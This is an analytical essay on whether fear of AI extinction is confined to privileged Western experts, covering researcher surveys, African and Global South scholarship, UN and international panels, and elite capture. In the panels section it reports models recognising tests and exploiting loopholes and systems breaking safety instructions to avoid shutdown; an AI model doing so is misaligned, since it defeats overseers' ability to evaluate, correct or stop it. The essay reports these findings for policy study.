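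The 3.4 per cent does not contradict a median extinction estimate of 5 per cent, because the London survey measured how many researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, not how likely they thought it was. A researcher may think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity this century and is almost certain to fill next year's election with fake videos, and she could honestly name fake videos as her greatest worry. If every AI researcher ranked extinction second, the London figure for it would be zero.

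AI Impacts' own respondents ranked harms in a similar way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86 per cent said "substantial" or "extreme", the highest figure for any scenario. Seventy-three per cent gave one of those answers for AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That seems too harsh, because the survey also asked about inequality, bias and authoritarian rule, but it is a reasonable criticism of the extinction questions.

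The figure of 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent), both of which overlap with existential risk as most people in the field use the term. Because the team could place a single answer in up to three categories, the combined share could be anywhere from 4.0 per cent, if the overlap were complete, to 8.4 per cent, if there were none.

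Some answers in the two extra categories probably weren't about catastrophe. The example printed for alignment and control is about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which could describe a bank's loan software. But someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic would presumably be counted under malicious use, in the largest category. The share whose greatest worry was a catastrophe of any kind could therefore be above 8.4 per cent, though we can't calculate by how much from the published figures.

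Sorting thousands of short answers also takes judgment. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the team, acknowledges this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and notes that respondents often wrote of "misuse" without explaining who would misuse what. The team's example of incorrect or inappropriate use is a tool that could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice than error. Because the categories are so fuzzy, a difference of one or two percentage points between neighbouring worries means very little.

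Even so, the London result is a real problem for the claim that AI researchers everywhere are alarmed about extinction, because most respondents gave a different answer when unprompted. Together, the two surveys suggest that many researchers think the risk is worth taking seriously, but few think of it first.

#### How far the survey reached

The sample is more international than any of the open letters, but less so than "92 countries" suggests. Among the 3,765 people who named the country where they worked, 25 per cent were in the United States, 11 per cent in the United Kingdom, 8 per cent in China and 29 per cent in the European Union. The team counts 714 respondents, or 17 per cent of the sample, in low- and middle-income countries. About 430 of these were in China or India, and the other 285 or so were spread over 45 countries, an average of about six people each.

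The questionnaire was only in English, and everyone invited had published in English. That probably excludes few active machine learning researchers, since the field's main conferences are in English. It may exclude people who study AI's effects on a particular country and publish in the local language.

More importantly, O'Donovan and colleagues looked for differences in worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, but not by country or region. Their survey shows that existential risk was rarely the top worry in a broad international sample, but not whether researchers in Lagos or Shanghai named it more or less often than researchers in San Francisco, which is what the privilege charge and the reply to it are about.

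The comparison by employer is more useful. According to Karanam, about 3 per cent named existential risk in both academia and industry. The 2023 survey, run by a team with very different sympathies and methods, also found no gap between the two groups on the chance of extinction. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If their employers profit from fear, that has not made these researchers more fearful.

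Concern about existential risk varied more with what people expected AI to become than with where they worked. About half the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5 per cent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A critic could still argue that social position shapes what people expect of AI, but would then have to explain why academics and company staff, whose positions differ so much, named existential risk equally often.

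One result favours the critics. In the London survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted, from earlier work in feminist sociology, that researchers in marginalised groups would have different priorities because of their standpoint. Crawford made a similar point in 2016 about who is able to overlook biased software. Standpoint evidently affects how much some people worry about bias, but that doesn't make it the reason other people worry about extinction. The paper reports no comparison of how much men and women worry about extinction.

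#### Who answered in London

The London survey's response rate depends on who is counted, so a quoted figure should specify this. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the people invited, 5.3 per cent finished it. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people (4.3 per cent of those invited), and 3,718 (3.7 per cent) wrote down a greatest worry.

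All of these response rates are well below AI Impacts' 15 per cent. Some of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated, because AI Impacts left out addresses that did not work, while the London team divided by everyone on its list. Payment probably explains much of the rest. AI Impacts found in a pilot that its $50 payment raised the response rate substantially, and the London team paid nothing. An unpaid survey tends to attract people who care about the subject, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents were partly self-selected.

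It is hard to say which way this biases the 3.4 per cent. People who are very afraid of extinction have a strong reason to answer a questionnaire about AI, but so do people tired of hearing about it. More than 5 per cent of the answers named hype as the greatest worry, which suggests that many of the second group took part.

### Explosive growth and lower thresholds

Academics and company researchers differ more over how fast AI will improve. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than people at the leading laboratories were. Their interviewees also reported scepticism in China.

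The gap may exist because laboratory staff work with models that outsiders have not seen, and so know more. It may also exist because their careers, and often their shares, would gain from rapid progress, which may incline them to believe in it. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and 25 people are too few to settle how large the gap is. Self-interest would explain a belief in fast progress, but that is only one part of the fear, since someone can expect an explosion and look forward to it.

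Belief in an intelligence explosion extended beyond AI laboratories in 2023. AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be broadly right as wrong, much as in 2016 and 2022. But on a related question, the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level. Many researchers seem to have taken the argument seriously without expecting AI to improve that quickly.

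Academics may also doubt current methods of building artificial general intelligence more than they doubt that it can be built. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. A researcher can hold that view and still expect somebody to find a better approach.

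Estimates in more recent surveys can be much higher because the questions cover much smaller disasters. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

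A headline saying "experts expect an AI catastrophe" would seriously misrepresent this result, because fifty deaths is about the toll of one bad railway accident. The result also doesn't support the claim that most experts expect extinction. People chosen for their forecasting record were at least as worried as the experts, which is a small piece of evidence against the charge of privilege. If only insiders had reason to exaggerate the danger, these forecasters should have rated it lower than the experts did.

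None of these surveys asked the same questions of random samples of researchers working in China and in the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes asking AI experts in both countries what they think the risks are and which remedies look most promising. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, with perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries. To test the reply that experts elsewhere worry too, the survey would have to record where people work as well as where they studied, and offer the questions in Chinese. It would also need to ask for both a probability of extinction and each person's greatest worry, because the 2023 and 2024 surveys gave very different impressions by each asking for only one.

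## What experts in Africa, South Asia and Latin America say

China is one of the two countries that build most of the world's advanced AI, so its scientists cannot represent everyone outside the West. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Experts in Africa, South Asia and Latin America mostly study systems that others built. Few of them have signed the statements on extinction, and the surveys of AI researchers do not report their views separately.

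Experts who have written about the danger disagree with one another. Some think their governments should already be concerned about advanced AI, including the chance that it escapes control. Others want to change what counts as an existential risk, or think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

### The case for worrying about advanced AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for concern in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. He and his co-authors define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They do not count China as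 part of the Global South.

They argue that AI could hurt the economies of the many poorer countries that sell cheap labour to richer ones. If AI can handle telemarketing and computer support, Western companies have less reason to send that work abroad, and robots could later have the same effect on factory jobs. Most of the gains would go to the countries that build the systems.

Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars in poorer countries more likely and more destructive. Autonomous weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes fighting politically easier. Armed groups that cannot build such weapons may get them from foreign backers, as factions in Sudan have allegedly done with drones. Dictators could use AI to watch more people for less money, and a machine is less likely than a soldier to refuse an order out of conscience. Manipulation may work better where people trust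 AI more, and one international study found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust it more than people in rich countries do. Systems trained mainly on Western data could also push aside local cultures.

Only one of their six arguments concerns loss of control. The argument, which closely resembles the one in the Science paper by Bengio, Hinton and others, is that flawed training could produce a system that resists being shut down. Abungu and colleagues think the result could be mass death, possibly extinction. They add that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology.

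They cite the Science paper and take the argument that AI might escape control largely from researchers in North America and Britain, so they add little independent evidence for it. Their own contribution is the analysis of who would suffer most from advanced AI, and most of it doesn't depend on AI causing extinction.

Abungu and colleagues accept that poor countries have few AI experts and many urgent problems. But they argue that waiting would leave these countries with even less influence over companies in California, since people can easily get round a national software ban with a virtual private network. They want governments to appoint study groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the companies and Western states while the systems are still in development. This is a good argument for acting early, but they give little reason to think that the companies would listen.

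### A $200 billion disaster in Kenya and in Britain

Abungu was also a lead author of a more technical paper, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), that examines which severe dangers the usual safety tests would miss in Africa. The paper counts a danger as severe if AI could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its annual output, a threshold far below extinction.

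They chose a percentage because AI companies set their own thresholds in hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output, and Britain could cover it from reserves, insurance and borrowing. The same loss would be about 150 per cent of Kenya's annual output and 20 times its foreign reserves. In São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, a loss of about $40 million would count as severe.

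Ireri and colleagues separate the source of a danger (hazard) from the weaknesses that let it do harm (vulnerability) and the number of people and systems in its way (exposure). Their example is malaria. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s used much the same methods everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but it failed in much of Africa, where health services were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. An AI system that passes its tests in California could fail in a Kenyan hospital for similar reasons.

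They concluded that misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, does not take a distinct form in Africa. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a system that cheats on its target is as likely to do so in Africa as elsewhere. But African conditions could reveal hidden faults, for example when people use a system in a language that was rare in its training data.

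Those conditions could also weaken human control. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A power cut could disable a warning system, and a slow connection could keep a person from stopping an AI agent in time. The agent could then escape control without outwitting its overseers. This argument draws much more on African conditions than on Silicon Valley thinking, so it is fairly good evidence of independent thought. However, it describes a local disaster and gives no reason to expect human extinction.

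### What the safety groups work on

Other African specialists put elections, jobs and foreign dependence ahead of extinction. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, include existential risks in their definition of AI safety and say that the risks of the most advanced models are universal. But the 25 authors spend most of their discussion of risk on matters such as faked recordings in Kenya's 2022 election and the use of Chinese and American cloud services. Under the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control", they discuss drones, mercenaries and extremists who might hijack AI-enabled weapons, but not an AI that resists its makers.

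Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and they call for an African AI safety institute. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) also call for a working group of experts, because they expect advanced AI to harm Africa disproportionately.

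Several African groups already work on AI safety. AI Safety Hub Nigeria trains Nigerians for careers in AI safety and biosecurity, and wants Africans to be present when others make decisions about advanced AI. The African Hub on AI Safety, at the University of Cape Town, works on subjects that include synthetic content and disinformation. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the hub, told IT-Online that much of the world's AI safety work had focused on existential risks. He called those risks important but said that African problems had been neglected. His view is probably close to typical of these groups, though nobody has surveyed them.

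A small, overlapping group of people wrote the four African papers described here, so the papers are not four separate samples of African opinion. Abungu co-wrote all four, and Shock, Stephanie Kasaon, Joanna Wiaterek and Chinasa Okolo each worked on two.

Comparable work from South Asia and Latin America is harder to find. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned in 2023 to survey the evidence. He endorsed tests for dangerous abilities and wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. But he is a politician who was about to host an international AI summit. Latin American experts appear mostly as signatories or panel members, which reveals much less about their reasoning than a paper would.

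### Existential for whom

Singh and Vale wrote *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* for a series by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They object to the usual idea of existential risk, arguing that a society's vulnerability and exposure help determine what is existential for it. Something a rich country would survive may destroy a poor community. They conclude that AI already threatens people in the Global South with harms as large and as morally significant as those in stories about superintelligence.

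Their military example is autonomous weapons, which they say richer countries mostly use against people in poorer ones. They cite a 2021 report by UN experts on Libya, which described attacks on retreating forces by weapons that could find targets without human help. Their economic example is the Philippines, where chatbots threaten call-centre jobs and the state may be unable to support those who lose them. They also point to the mines that supply the AI industry and the electronic waste that rich countries send to poorer ones.

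Singh and Vale then turn to Nick Bostrom, who counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They reply that a world which avoids rogue AI, but only through ecological collapse and mass misery in the South, should count too. The argument is clever because it accepts Bostrom's definition and disputes only what falls under it. It works best for permanent harms, and the loss of call-centre jobs is probably not permanent.

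The evidence for present harm on an existential scale is weak. Singh and Vale give no estimate of how many people AI has killed or might soon kill. One of their sources on civilian deaths is a study of drone strikes from 2012, when human pilots controlled armed drones remotely. Those deaths, though terrible, are poor evidence about AI.

The best reply to their redefinition is that extinction would affect every country equally. Safety engineers often calculate risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and by vulnerability. Exposure and vulnerability differ greatly between Kenya and Britain in a financial crash or a cyberattack, but if AI killed everyone, both would be at their maximum in every country. Most of the dead would be in the Global South, because most people live there.

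Singh and Vale are therefore right about catastrophes that some people survive, and the Kenyan example supports them, but they are much less convincing about extinction. This difference affects how experts should be counted, because someone who calls autonomous weapons an existential threat to Somalia has not said that AI might end humanity. It is also unclear whether Singh and Vale themselves should count as experts in poorer regions. Both were doctoral candidates at European universities, Singh at Edinburgh and Vale at Leiden, so a count by workplace would exclude them.

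### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The objection that fear of extinction takes attention from other harms also has supporters with posts in Africa. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), which makes this objection, has five authors, all ethicists. Caesar Atuire works at the University of Ghana and at Oxford. Nancy Jecker, the bioethicist who told the University of Washington that tech workers rarely face biased algorithms, also has a post at the University of Johannesburg. The other three work in North America.

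Jecker and colleagues argue that a dramatic danger gets more attention than its probability deserves. They share the earlier critics' suspicion of AI companies' motives and their concern about biased software. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, the average household generated no digital data, so AI systems have no data about it to learn from. Jecker and colleagues also assume that nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity, and they think it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about those.

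Part of their case is that longtermism is a Western, utilitarian view that asks people to care equally about everyone, however distant. They say the African ethic of ubuntu allows some partiality towards family and community, and therefore towards people alive today. But they also cite a philosopher who finds in African thought a single community of past, present and future generations. Abungu and colleagues draw on similar traditions to argue the opposite, that extinction would betray a duty to descendants. African ethics, like Western ethics, evidently doesn't settle the question.

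Some of their other arguments are weaker. They say that if AI ended humanity, it would not wrong the people who would then never be born. Even if that is true, it leaves out the billions of living people who would die. They also cite a poll in which scientists worried mainly about errors, bias and fraud, but the poll was about AI tools in research, so the scientists were unlikely to bring up extinction.

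The best evidence against the claim about attention is still Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In one of the three, participants who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger repeat found no drop. All the participants were in the United States or Britain, so the experiments are not direct evidence about readers in Accra, and they are even weaker evidence about how ministries and donors spend money.

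Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the Cape Town hub, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. Britain did more than most countries to put advanced AI on the diplomatic agenda, and it is also paying for work on disinformation in Africa under the name of AI safety. One grant doesn't show how the rest of the money is spent, but it is a small counterexample to the idea that the two kinds of work can't share a budget.

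Jecker and colleagues conclude that people should take the risk of extinction seriously alongside other urgent concerns, and Shock and Segun would probably agree. The practical disagreement is about how to divide money and attention.

### Panels that governments and the United Nations choose

Experts from these regions are better represented on two official panels than on any signed statement. For the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 countries, not including the United States, each nominated an adviser, as did the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the United Nations. The General Assembly confirmed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reported that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries.

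| | Africa | South Asia | Latin America | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement (about 690 names) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 3% |
| Red-lines call (65 displayed names) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8% |
| *International AI Safety Report* (29 nominating countries) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 24% |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 33% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The extinction statement's row counts people by workplace, but the UN does not always list its panel members that way. For example, it lists Tegawendé Bissyandé under Burkina Faso, although he gave the University of Luxembourg as his affiliation when he co-wrote the African agenda with Segun. Counting by workplace would give Africa fewer than eight members, but the UN panel would still be far more international than the open letters.

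#### What the panels found

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. It reports that AI models more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after a model's release.

The UN panel was blunter, reporting in July 2026 that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", through both misuse and loss of control.

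That is a warning about control, and the panel's executive summary does not mention extinction. Its co-chairs went a little further when they presented the report. In statements the United Nations (2026) published, Yoshua Bengio said that science could not rule out AI causing catastrophic harm on its own, and the journalist Maria Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. Both had already signed the call for red lines.

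#### Whether nomination makes a fairer sample

People sign an open letter because they agree with it. A government can nominate to a panel an expert who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, so a panel is likely to include more of the sceptics whom letters leave out. The UN panel seems to include some. One member is the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Jecker and colleagues quote in support of looking past "dreams and nightmares about the distant future". In September, several members criticised the language of doom at the New York event that Global Times' Chinese site reported. If people with those doubts accept that reliable methods of control are lacking, their agreement is better evidence than the signatures of people who were already alarmed.

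However, it is hard to tell how far each member agrees. The UN report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* had even less say, since they gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the text. None of the 33 writers below Bengio lists an institution in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Kenya's nomination of an adviser does not mean that the adviser shares the writers' view of loss of control, let alone that Kenyan experts generally do.

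The writers also narrowed their 2026 report to risks from the most advanced systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 report had covered, and left these broader concerns to bodies such as the UN panel. Critics who think that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms can fairly cite this decision, although the UN panel did cover many of those harms.

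Nomination does little to find people without rank or official connections. Australia's nominee, for example, was a research director at the national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ministries in poorer countries probably choose in much the same way. The members also depend on other people's tests because, as the UN panel itself pointed out, most countries lack the expertise to examine the most advanced models. An expert in Kampala can judge whether published experiments are sound, but usually can't repeat them on the newest systems.

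The two panels also overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany serve on the UN panel and advise Bengio's report. Even so, the UN panel is the best evidence so far that specialists from poorer regions accept that people may lose control of AI. It does not show how many of them fear extinction. An anonymous vote on that question by the panel's 40 members would be better evidence than their joint report.

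## Whether the signatories share wealth, training and interests

Adding experts from Beijing to a list of worried scientists answers the charge of privilege only if they differ from the people already on it. A critic can say that they don't, and that elite opinion has merely spread across borders. Elites here are people in any country with unusual wealth, institutional rank or access to governments.

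"Privileged technologist" is too vague to test against anyone's career, but it combines features that are easier to check: wealth, a technical profession, training in the West, company ties, access to governments, and little exposure to the harms AI does now.

### Eight careers

The table covers seven experts cited as evidence that concern extends beyond privileged technologists. It also includes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing red lines and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, to represent academics outside industry. "None listed" means that IDAIS gives no company post for that person, who may still own shares or do consulting.

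| | Field | Doctorate | Company ties | Money from technology | Access to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer science | Harvard; Illinois | Reportedly advises Pony.ai | Not known | Presented IDAIS texts to Chinese officials |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Electrical engineering | George Washington | Microsoft, then Baidu | Very likely | Ran Baidu's government relations |
| Zeng Yi | AI | Beijing University of Technology | None listed | Not known | UN advisory body on AI |
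| Xue Lan | Public policy | Carnegie Mellon | None listed | Not known | Helped to build China's AI safety association |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | McGill | Co-founded Element AI | Not known | Chairs the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer science | Edinburgh | Google, 2013–2023 | Yes | Met Chinese officials with IDAIS |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | Stanford | None listed | Not known | Testified to the US Senate |
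| Toby Ord | Philosophy | Oxford | None listed | None known | Advised the British prime minister's office |

Distance from present harms is left out because all eight would have the same entry. None of them is likely to lose a job or be denied parole because of a biased algorithm. That doesn't mean they are indifferent to present harms. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that Russell's book *Human Compatible* imagines people recklessly handing power to future machines but ignores how they already hand it to flawed ones. Yet Russell has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, which threaten people alive today.

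Only two of the eight clearly made a lot of money from technology. Hinton and two of his students sold a start-up to Google for $44 million. Zhang was a Microsoft executive for 16 years and president of Baidu for five, according to his official Tsinghua University biography, *Ya-Qin Zhang*. At Baidu he also oversaw new investments and government relations (Committee of 100, *Ya-Qin Zhang*). Ord, by contrast, pledged in 2009 to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. The others are presumably comfortable, as senior professors usually are, but far less wealthy than the owners of AI companies.

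Yao's link to a company is uncertain. *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, an entry in the business directory The Org, lists him as chief adviser, apparently to the self-driving car company Pony.ai. He may own no shares in it, and a ban on AI that copies itself would hardly affect a driverless taxi company.

The critics' best evidence is where the experts trained. Three of the four Chinese experts have American doctorates, and only Zeng earned his in China. Yao was born in Shanghai and grew up in Taiwan, according to ASHK's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. His official biography, Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton from 1975 to 2004, so he had spent most of his adult life in American universities before he joined Tsinghua. Zhang finished his doctorate in Washington by the age of 23. In a tribute on George Washington University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he later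 said that the university had "completely transformed my life".

But they can't have learned the modern case for AI catastrophe as students. Zhang earned his doctorate in the 1980s, and Yao left Princeton ten years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. They could have met an older version of the idea, since Grba traces runaway AI to the computer scientist John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s. Jack Good proposed a model of self-improving machines two decades later. Their years in America seem more likely to have given them fluent English and Western colleagues, which would explain why they heard the argument early and why organisers knew whom to invite, but not why they found it convincing.

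### A community with its own money

Some critics attribute fear of AI catastrophe to the community that spreads it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It has grown since the early 2000s out of longtermism, existential risk research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. They identify four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company. Members carry their ideas into industry, universities and policy organisations.

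The researchers began their work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily through the FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching. She said some of them saw the money as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed wondered at the time whether the community would last another year, but it kept growing after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed.

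Other donors were already involved. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described support from several philanthropies and individual technology billionaires, and a pool of about $20 million in National Science Foundation grants that the community had helped to set up. She later said, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that ideas about artificial general intelligence receive far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI. She gave no figures, and her comparison seems to include money for building such systems as well as for making them safe, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from fear of catastrophe.

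Funding may also be hard to trace. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on the community's forums suggest omitting or playing down a project's link to effective altruism. She contrasted this with tobacco research, where scientists have to disclose who funds them. An academic's official biography wouldn't show that a crypto fund had paid for a semester's leave, so "none listed" doesn't rule out such funding.

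This account fits young researchers much better than the famous signatories. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities. Yao won his Turing Award in 2000 and Hinton had been a leading researcher since the 1980s, so neither needed career advice from a forum. Ahmed heard about effective altruism in 2019, during fieldwork in China, from Californian acquaintances who were also there. The ideas therefore had at least one route into the country, but that doesn't show that Yao or Zhang encountered them that way.

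Ord, by contrast, helped to found effective altruism, and Ahmed lists *The Precipice* among the books that new members read. Of the eight, he shows the least sign of a financial motive and has the closest ties to the community. His concern should therefore persuade a critic who suspects the signatories of seeking profit, but it should carry little weight with one who suspects that a small circle is persuading itself.

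Donors can also sustain a concern they didn't create, and can affect which experts the public hears without changing any expert's mind. Russell was warning about advanced AI in the press by 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy gave his centre at Berkeley more than $5 million to get started, so the grant can't explain his original worry. But it paid for students and staff that an unworried professor wouldn't have had, and the American foundations that fund IDAIS have similarly helped worried scientists to be heard.

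Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed in the community were "very earnest", and that those who want to stop AI development altogether are not especially well funded. If donors' money were producing the fear, the most frightened people should be better funded. Her study also doesn't compare the community with other sciences, which have their own career networks, favourite books and generous donors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on her study to recommend that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims, because the community relies so heavily on trust and reputation.

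### What elite capture would predict

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, gives a more general theory of why including people from groups that are usually left out may change little. He defines elite capture as "the control over political agendas and resources by a group's most advantaged people". He begins with a white journalist who offered to give him a story about poor Black neighbourhoods because he is Black. Táíwò, a professor whose Nigerian parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, had never lived in one. If he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he writes, he and the journalist probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

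Táíwò argues that the selection that brings people into influential rooms also makes them unlike those they seem to represent. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. *Power to the People*, The Raven's review of his book on the subject, adds that elites don't need to control what people think if they can control what gets rewarded.

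Táíwò wasn't writing about AI, but his theory can be tested against the dialogues. It predicts that the Chinese guests will be unusually similar to their Western hosts, and the three with American doctorates fit that well. Zeng's training fits less well, though he sat on a UN advisory body. The theory also predicts that the agenda will neglect what worries less powerful people. The Beijing students in Corvino and Li's survey worried most about surveillance, but none of the five red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing that spring concerns surveillance.

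The scientists may have left this out because they were about to show their text to senior Chinese officials, who were unlikely to welcome a red line against monitoring citizens. If so, an elite still shaped the agenda, but it was the Chinese government rather than Silicon Valley. The omission may also reflect the meeting's focus on extreme risks from the start. And students at Peking and Tsinghua are not a disadvantaged group either.

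Elite capture is therefore a good reason not to treat Yao or Zhang as a spokesman for ordinary Chinese people, but a much weaker reason to doubt what they say about AI. The theory concerns whose priorities get attention, and a professor who doesn't represent most Chinese people can still be right about how AI might fail.

### A test that every expert fails

Most experts on most subjects would also count as privileged by these measures. A cholera specialist at the World Health Organization probably has a doctorate from a well-known university, a secure salary, access to health ministers and clean water at home. Few people would ignore the specialist's warning about a contaminated well for those reasons, though they are the same reasons given for dismissing Hinton on AI. A test based on rank and comfort would reject almost every expert, so it can't separate good advice from bad.

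The experts whom critics prefer would count as privileged too. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that policymakers should turn to people who study the social aspects of AI "equally, if not first, over technical experts". Those people are also mostly academics, and Ahmed has held posts at Princeton and UCLA. They have studied things that most engineers haven't, which is a good argument for consulting them, but that argument doesn't depend on their being less privileged.

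Táíwò's own main example supports relying on experts whose work others can check. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a local river, and residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later brought the official lead level within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. The residents joined forces with outside scientists who had the laboratories to prove the department wrong, and their campaign eventually led to a $600 million settlement. Both sides had credentialed experts, so the dispute had to be settled by measurements rather than credentials. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many residents, but this shared identity didn't help them.

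The comparison with cholera is limited because forecasts of extinction are harder to check. A cholera specialist can point to patients, and Flint's residents could test their water, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions. When listeners can check less, they rely more on the speaker's standing, so how the speaker gained it matters more. The critics' suspicion is therefore more reasonable about a forecast of extinction than about the Shanghai signatories' claim about existing systems, which other researchers can test.

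### Rivals and people with something to lose

If shared interests explain the warnings, the signatories should gain from them. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely. He and Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, and it must have been hard for them to say that their life's work might end in disaster. The warnings have also brought them attention and influence, and Bengio now holds senior roles on both of the main international panels. But both men were already among the most honoured people in their field, so they needed attention less than most.

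The signatories also include people whose employers compete. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, both signed the Venice statement. The chip restrictions that Anthropic supports would hurt companies like Tang's. It is hard to think of a rule on AI that would protect both employers from competition.

They could still share an interest in publicity, because talk of dangerously powerful AI makes every AI company look important. That interest might explain a vague warning, but it doesn't explain the Venice text well, since the safety case the signatories wanted before any release would take both companies time and money.

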